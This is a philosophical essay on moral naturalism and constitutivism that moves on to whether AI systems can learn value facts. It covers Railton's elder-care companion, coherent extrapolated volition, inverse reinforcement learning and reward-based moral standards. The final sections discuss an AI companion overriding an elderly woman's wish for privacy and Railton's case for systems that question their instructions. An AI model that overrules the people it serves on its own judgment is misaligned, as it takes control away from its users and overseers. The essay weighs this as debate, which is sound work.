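Christine Korsgaard thinks that realists of every kind fail to answer someone who asks, "Why should I be moral?" In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says this question arises when we are morally required to do something hard, and that being told that obligations really exist doesn't help. She looks for an answer in what it is to act at all, a strategy philosophers call *constitutivism*. If everyone who acts is subject to certain standards, the knave can't escape them by having unusual desires.

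Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, explains the appeal of constitutivism with the example of a ladder. A builder may ask why her ladder needs rungs, and we can answer that nobody could climb it without them. If she then asks why it should help anyone to climb, she has not understood what a ladder is. Constitutivists hope to end questions about action in the same way, by appealing to what action is.

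In her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that acting is making oneself into a unified agent, and that good actions do this well. Silverstein objects that this leaves no room for bad actions. If an action is whatever unifies the agent, then behaviour that fails to do so is not an action at all, and so can't be a bad one. Korsgaard says that actions come in degrees, but then the worse someone behaves, the less the standard applies to him. Silverstein quotes Railton's remark that dismissing such a person as not one of us is "xenophobia, not criticism".

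Velleman avoids this problem by arguing that action has an aim people can fail to achieve. He thinks that everyone who acts is trying to understand what she is doing, and that she acts correctly if she succeeds. A person who does something that makes no sense to her still acts, but she acts incorrectly.

Silverstein objects that an aim sets only a standard of *success*. If I try to throw some paper into a bin and it lands on the floor, I have failed, but it does not follow that I had any reason to aim for the bin. We could add that people have reason to pursue their aims, but that is a normative principle, and constitutivists promised to do without one. Functions don't help either, as the malfunctioning tapeworm suggested. Silverstein can judge that his wife would make a terrible assassin without finding fault with her.

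David Enoch made a related objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose trying to understand oneself is essential to being an agent. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is much like an agent but lacks that aim, and asks why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent. Checkmate is essential to chess, but this gives you a reason to pursue it only if you have a reason to play. Constitutivists answer that nobody can stop being an agent and that even asking for a reason is something agents do. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't by itself give you a reason to play it well.

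Silverstein thinks constitutivists can repair their theory only by saying in non-normative terms what reasons are. He proposes that a reason for action just is a consideration that figures in successful practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that achieves its aim. Since agency and practical reasoning have the same aim, facts about agency would then determine what reasons people have. This also suggests an answer to Enoch, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent can only be asking for a consideration of this kind.

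On this proposal, constitutivism is no longer an alternative to reductive naturalism. Silverstein expects to face Moore's open question and is fairly confident that he can answer it, but he does not try to in that paper. Even if he can, Velleman's theory would not guarantee the knave a reason to be honest. It would explain why he is subject to reasons, but if the aim of action is self-understanding, a man who knows that he is a knave can make perfect sense of his own cheating.

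### Would a non-natural property do better?

Non-naturalists often claim that they can explain the authority of values and naturalists can't. In *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority* (2017), Shamik Dasgupta challenges non-naturalists to provide that explanation.

1. Non-naturalists say that goodness is a basic property of its own kind. Call it P.
2. If P were goodness, there would be an answer to the question of why we should promote P.
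3. Calling P "goodness" or "normative" does not answer this question, since the name is what needs justifying.
4. Non-naturalists have nothing else to tell us about P that would answer it.
5. So P is not goodness.

*A critique of Dasgupta's normative argument against moral non-naturalism* replies that the argument rests on a false assumption. A non-naturalist could reject step 2 by saying that explanations must end somewhere, and that nothing further explains why good things are worth promoting. Parfit's view that we can't helpfully define "counting in favour" fits this answer well. But if non-naturalists can stop there, it is unclear why naturalists can't also say that nothing further explains why people's needs are worth meeting. Non-naturalists will answer that needs are the wrong kind of thing to have built-in authority, but Laskowski gave us reason to distrust that impression.

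Richard Chappell offers a better defence in *Why Care about Non-Natural Reasons?* He says that we should care about people and their suffering, not about the non-natural property that marks them as worth caring about. This makes non-naturalists seem less strange, but it also removes an objection to Boyd and Railton. They too can say that Clara should care about her friends and the stranger, not about a cluster of properties or the wishes of an ideal advisor.

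A related argument is that if normative judgments were beliefs about non-natural properties, people who came to believe that there were no such properties should tend to give up those judgments. According to *A Menagerie of Duties?*, they would not. Someone who stopped believing in non-natural properties would presumably still think that torture is wrong. Non-naturalists might reply that people do not always recognise what their beliefs commit them to, but naturalists have given the same reply about "good" since Moore.

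Non-naturalists, unlike Railton, can still claim that the knave has a reason to be honest whatever he wants. Dasgupta challenges them to explain what P contributes to that claim. If the knave learns that his cheating is unjust and also has some non-natural property, he can still ask why that property should matter to him.

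## Whether value facts can be learned by or specified for AI systems

Railton's knave understands justice but still asks why it should matter to him, and a machine might be in the same position. Some philosophers and AI researchers have therefore taken up the dispute over naturalism. They want AI systems to act well, and need to know whether there are any facts about value for these systems to learn.

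In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton describes a computerised companion that looks after an elderly woman. It detects a worrying change in one of her vital signs, but she doesn't want her doctor to know, perhaps because he might prescribe something she won't like. Railton hopes that such a system could consider whether her preference is really in her interest before going along with it.

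We can ask four questions about the companion. Is there a fact about what it ought to do? Could its designers write that fact down? Could it learn the fact from what people say and do? And would it act on the fact if it learned it? An answer to one may settle little about the others. If hedonism is true, for example, designers can state in a few words what is good for Edith, but the companion may have no way to measure her pleasure. An expressivist thinks there is no such fact, but she may still want the companion to learn which attitudes people have.

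### Is there a fact to learn?

Naturalists say there is a fact of the matter. For Railton, what is good for Edith depends on what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed, and what is right depends on everyone's interests. For Copp, the answer depends on what the best moral code for her society requires of people who know others' secrets. Either way, the companion would have to study people rather than rely on pure reasoning, because these facts depend on what human beings are like.

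In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) describes a different kind of realism, which compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A correct proof is correct whether a human, a machine or an extraterrestrial finds it. If moral truths are like this, she thinks there is a decent chance that people and AI systems will come to agree about them, but not a certainty, because nobody has settled what those truths are or how to discover them. Naturalists can also hope for agreement, but it would be more like agreement between two teams of doctors who have examined the same patients.

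Railton argues that designers can't avoid the question by surveying the public. Average moral opinion has changed a lot in the last two or three hundred years. We think it has improved in some ways and could improve further, so a decent ethics for AI must allow for correction. This is a good objection to copying current opinion, but it doesn't establish that there are moral facts. Railton himself says that pragmatists and Kantians could make the same point.

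He also thinks designers can make progress before anyone identifies the true moral theory. Statisticians disagree about the nature of evidence, but engineers can still build a robot that learns about its surroundings and reaches conclusions most of the rival schools would accept. Nearly all moral theories likewise take everyone's interests seriously and require us to treat similar cases alike. This overlap would rule out a companion that ignored Edith altogether. It is less helpful for deciding whether her health matters more than her privacy, because the theories disagree about that.

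### Can designers write it down?

A reductive naturalist says in non-moral terms what goodness is, which seems to be what designers need, but a reduction can be true without being much use as an instruction. Once chemists knew that water is H2O, they could test a sample for hydrogen and oxygen, but the companion can't test an action by consulting a fully informed Edith. Finlay's theory would give it plenty of probabilities to learn, but someone would still have to tell it which end to serve. Foot's theory describes what makes a human being defective, and it is unclear what would follow for a machine.

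Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, doubts that "programming in" principles would work even if philosophers agreed on them. Applying principles requires knowledge they don't contain, such as what counts as a harm in a particular case, how serious it is, and when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, but said no strict rule determines which is weightier when they conflict. The companion would face such a conflict between keeping Edith's confidence and protecting her from harm.

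Sekatskaya points out that even experts have no common list of values, and still argue about whether it is right to lie for a greater good or to legalise euthanasia. She rightly adds that this disagreement doesn't show there are no moral truths. It does mean that designers who write a list are likely to include some of their own mistakes. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. They might have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle.

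If Boyd is right that goodness is a cluster of properties, there is no formula for it that we could write down for an AI system. The natural alternative is for the system to learn from examples, as medical students learn to recognise health by examining patients. But the examples must be of goodness. A system that learned from people who used moral words to enforce obedience might learn to detect disobedience instead.

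### Learning as children do

Railton proposes that machines might learn ethics in something like the way infants do. He is interested in what he calls sensitivity to ethical concerns, a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately.

1. Infants try to predict what will happen around them. Other people matter most to them, so they learn to model minds as well as objects. By nine months they can recognise someone's goal from her behaviour.
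2. They predict better if they can represent how things are apart from their own point of view. An infant may notice, for instance, whether an adult is competent and helpful in dealing with other people.
3. These representations include much of what moral judgment requires, such as other people's needs, their intentions, and whether they can be trusted.
4. Infants begin by trusting their senses and the people who care for them, and become more selective as they learn. A child who waited for proof that her eyes were reliable could never gather any.
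5. They also begin by cooperating. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger finish a task, without encouragement or reward.

Children then use what they have learned to question the adults who teach them. Three- and four-year-olds will raise their hands before speaking if a substitute teacher tells them to, but if she tells them to jab the child next to them with a pencil, they refuse and explain that it would hurt.

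Railton suggests that a machine with some curiosity and a default willingness to trust and cooperate might acquire similar skills by working with people. He compares this to the way AI systems have learned a great deal of grammar from text without anyone programming in the rules. He admits he has no expertise in building such a machine, but this is one way the companion could come to represent Edith's needs separately from her stated wishes.

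In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton says that moral distinctions are learnable because they depend on real differences in the world, even though they don't reduce to physical ones. But dependence alone is not enough, because if good acts had nothing in common except that each fits some description on Jackson's endless list, no number of examples would help a learner judge a new case. Railton's argument also requires good acts to be alike in some more manageable way, as living things are.

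### What Railton's students said about trolleys

Part of Railton's evidence that people do find manageable patterns comes from polls in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan. The students considered a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. About 80% said one should pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. But about 75% said one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute the difference to an automatic revulsion at killing someone with one's own muscles.

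Railton tested that explanation with two new cases. In "Beckon", you save the five by beckoning to a large man, who steps in front of the trolley. No one touches him, yet 60% to 70% of the students said one shouldn't beckon. In "Wave", you wave the five off the track, but another worker sees the gesture too, steps the same way and dies. Between 70% and 90% said one should wave.

Railton also asked students whether they would trust a roommate who had acted in each of these ways. Most said pulling the lever or waving would make no difference, but 70% to 80% would have less trust in someone who pushed the man, and they answered similarly about beckoning. He proposes that they judge an act partly by imagining the kind of person who would do it. If so, they have sophisticated knowledge that nobody taught them as a rule.

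As Railton says, these were not controlled experiments, and his explanation is incomplete. Between 25% and 30% of the students thought one should push the man, but only about 5% said they would have more trust in a roommate who had done so. So most of those who approved of the act would not have trusted the person more for it, and they must have been judging the act in some other way.

Another of his polls shows why predicting such answers is not the same as knowing what is right. He asked his classes whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall and kill its passenger to avoid killing five pedestrians. Over several years, the share who said yes rose from 35% to 65%. A system that perfectly predicted each class's answers would have changed its own answer from no to yes, but its predictions would not have shown which class was right.

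Railton's best example of moral learning is the change in straight people's attitudes toward gay people. When he was young, many straight people believed falsehoods about gay people. He says they were relying on a bad dataset, which they corrected when more gay people came out and turned out to be friends and colleagues they already admired. An AI system trained on the earlier judgments would have learned to predict condemnation. To learn about value the way these people did, a system needs evidence about how people live as well as what others think of them.

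Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Sekatskaya objects that these people are rarely experts in ethics and that the method also rewards answers for sounding confident. A naturalist can still treat these choices as evidence of what is valuable, because human needs may influence them, but she should expect the model to learn everything else that influences them too.

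### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI system should do what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He meant this as a way to avoid both listing today's values and copying today's opinions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version. The system would work out what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings.

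Like Railton's theory of the informed self, this theory starts with an actual person, improves her knowledge and thinking, and treats what the improved person would want as guidance. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, and they recommended "ideal preference" theories of this kind for machine ethics.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* calls theories like Railton's metaphysical and Yudkowsky's epistemic. Railton is trying to say what a person's good is, whereas Yudkowsky wants a procedure for finding out what to do. Yudkowsky can therefore accept that an advisor recommends things because they are good, and not the other way round, just as a doctor's advice can be excellent evidence of what is healthy without making it healthy.

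Other objections to full information do apply to AI systems. Rosati's example suggested that what someone would want might depend on the order in which she learned things. Railton can reply that in such cases there is no fact about which life is better for her, just as there is no fact about how many grains make a heap. But if a machine has to act, its designers must still choose an order or find some way to combine the results. Loeb's worry that a fully informed person might be too strange to advise us also becomes more serious if a powerful system is going to carry out the advice.

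Yudkowsky's proposal has other difficulties. If human beings could settle into incompatible ways of life, as Boyd feared, their informed selves might agree on very little. The proposal consults only existing people, so future generations and animals count only if existing people would want them to, whereas Railton's standard of rightness counts everyone's interests directly. And if the procedure is only a way of discovering value facts, we need a reason to think it works. Railton can supply one for a person's own good, since he thinks her good depends on what she would want if she were informed. Someone who believes in independent moral truths must explain why knowing more and thinking faster would lead people to them.

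### The same behaviour, opposite goals

An AI system would need to know what Edith wants now and which of her choices are mistakes before it could work out what an improved Edith would want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer goals that would explain someone's behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a system cannot infer both a person's goals and her errors from behaviour alone.

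A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose that every week Edith can either tell her doctor about her symptoms or keep quiet, and that she keeps quiet nine times out of ten. Let U be how much more she values keeping quiet than telling him. Let b measure how well her choices follow her values. If b is large, she almost always chooses what she values more. If it is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is negative, she tends to choose what she values less. A common model of choice then gives

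P(quiet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bU)).

This probability is 90% whenever b times U is about 2.2, and very different people fit that description:

- With U = 2.2 and b = 1, Edith values her privacy and chooses fairly sensibly.
- With U = 22 and b = 0.1, she cares ten times as much about privacy but chooses erratically.
- With U = −2.2 and b = −1, she would rather tell the doctor but tends to do the opposite of what she wants, perhaps out of fear.

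The companion could watch her make this choice for years and learn only the product of the two numbers. Watching her in other situations wouldn't solve the problem, because any behavior that can be explained by her pursuing certain goals well can also be explained by her pursuing the opposite goals badly, or by her having no goals and simply following habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account that fits doesn't help either.

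1. Take the true account of Edith, which says what she wants, how she reasons and where she goes wrong.
2. Anyone who had this account could work out from it what she would do in any situation. So a full description of her behaviour need be hardly any longer than the true account.
3. Add one line to that description, saying that her only goal is to behave in exactly this way and that she never fails.
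4. The result fits everything she does, and is still hardly any longer than the true account.
5. So we can't rely on simplicity to favour the true account over one on which she never makes a mistake.

People understand each other because they make further assumptions. We assume that someone who winces is in pain, and that someone who bitterly regrets a choice probably made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions a machine would need "normative" and argue that it couldn't derive them from observation alone.

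### Is the missing assumption normative?

This is a problem for Railton as well as for engineers, because his informed Edith must be free of the actual Edith's errors. Her informed self might want her to tell the doctor if her silence comes from an irrational fear, but to keep quiet if it expresses how much she values her privacy. We can't find out what is good for her until we know why she is silent.

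A naturalist can answer that behaviour is only one kind of natural fact. In the interview, Railton says that the brain encodes value in its affective system, which also produces emotions. If so, neuroscientists might discover that Edith wants to tell her doctor and that some other process stops her. Millikan might ask instead what her fear was selected to do and whether it is doing that. Since the result concerns only what we can infer from behaviour, it doesn't show that there is no natural fact about what Edith wants.

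Someone must still decide which process in Edith's brain counts as wanting and which counts as interference. A false assumption about water eventually leads chemists to a false prediction, but the rival accounts of Edith all predict the same behaviour, so observing her can't correct a mistake about which process is wanting. If we classify a process as wanting because it would be *good* for Edith to follow it, we have judged what is good for her before applying the definition that was supposed to tell us.

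Naturalists can avoid this circle if the distinction between wants and errors is justified by helping psychologists explain how brains, feelings and choices are related. That is a reasonable hope, but naturalists would have to show that psychologists can draw the distinction without relying on views about how people ought to live.

### Rewards and moral standards

Designers can also give a system its goal directly. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that the system's behaviour can count as moral only if it meets a moral standard, not merely because it maximises reward. They would represent that standard as a reward function separate from the system's other goals.

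One of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples is Cake or Death, a toy problem that David Abel and colleagues analysed. A system is unsure whether it should bake three people a cake or kill them, and it can ask a companion first. Baking earns 1 point if cake is the right answer, killing earns 3 if death is the right answer, and a wrong choice earns nothing. If the two answers are equally likely, always baking earns 0.5 points on average, always killing earns 1.5, and asking first earns 2, so the system learns to ask. Abel and colleagues consider this sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that the system asks only because asking earns more points, and that the standard implies that killing three people is right if the answer is death.

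The example also shows that their own test is easy to satisfy. A reward function labelled "moral" provides a standard for judging behaviour, as the rules of chess do, but it may be a terrible standard. Knoks and Slavkovik leave the question of which standard is correct to moral theories, and naturalists would add that the answer depends on natural facts.

They make the more useful point that a single number leaves out reasons that were outweighed. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you are saving a drowning child, you do the right thing, but the promise was still a reason to go, which is why you apologise. Other researchers give a system several reward functions in a fixed order of importance. This keeps different reasons apart, but the same one always takes priority, whereas Edith's privacy should perhaps give way when her life is in danger but not whenever her blood pressure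 rises slightly.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that for a system to have an ethics of its own, and not just its designers', it would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models fail the first condition because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next word. This is a weak reason. As Sekatskaya points out in discussing a similar argument, developers train a model to predict words, but the best way to do that might involve an internal model of the world. To find out whether a language model can derive principles, we would have to study how it works and how it handles unfamiliar cases.

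Lu compares the chess program Deep Blue with AlphaGo, which plays Go. Few people credited Deep Blue with insight when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it relied on enormous calculation and on rules that people had given it. AlphaGo found new strategies, which professional players began to study. Lu suggests that if a system's new moral judgments taught people something in the same way, we might have good reason to say that it had its own ethics. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so players could check that AlphaGo's strange moves were good. A strange moral judgment might be a discovery or a mistake. Boyd could propose checking whether the judgment helps people meet their needs, but this would persuade only those who already accept that goodness consists in something like that.

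### Would a system that knew better act better?

Suppose the companion has learned that it ought to tell Edith's doctor. Sekatskaya observes that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to act on it. A free agent can break a moral law, unlike a law of physics. Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* says, roughly, that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate, but *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* reports that Bostrom thought it could be true even if Hume was wrong. For example, an internalist about moral judgment can accept that a machine might predict perfectly which acts are wrong without caring, but she will deny that it is making moral judgments.

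Railton is more hopeful that intelligence and ethical sensitivity go together. He cites research indicating that psychopaths have trouble controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. If the two capacities have a common basis, designers couldn't easily remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without making it less intelligent. But findings about psychopaths may not apply to machines, which don't have human brains. Railton also grants that some intelligent people do well by manipulating and exploiting others, but he answers that a whole community of such people would learn less than a cooperative one. That may be true, but a person who exploits others doesn't want everyone else to do the same.

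Railton says that an artificial system could understand people without sharing their feelings if it modelled their inner states and gave intrinsic weight to their goals. But a system could model people's inner states without giving their goals intrinsic weight. A swindler could use an accurate model of Edith's fears to frighten her, just as a good carer could use it to reassure her. Boyd holds that sympathy normally connects understanding with concern in human beings. A machine that detected needs without sympathy would need another source of concern.

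Sekatskaya gives a reason to think that a machine with such concern might keep it. She imagines a pill that would stop people caring about babies. Anyone who cares about babies would refuse it, even if offered a reward and with no risk of punishment. Similarly, a system that could rewrite itself might choose to keep its concern for people. But the thought experiment starts with someone who already cares, so it doesn't suggest that learning moral facts would make a system begin to care.

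Railton wants artificial systems to be able to question their instructions, as the children with the pencils did. But if the companion can overrule Edith when it thinks she is mistaken, it could also do so wrongly. When the interviewer asked how to balance the benefits of such independence against the danger of catastrophe, Railton said he wished he had an answer. His case for taking the risk is that systems with no moral independence would be "very willing servants" of anyone who wanted to use them to do harm.
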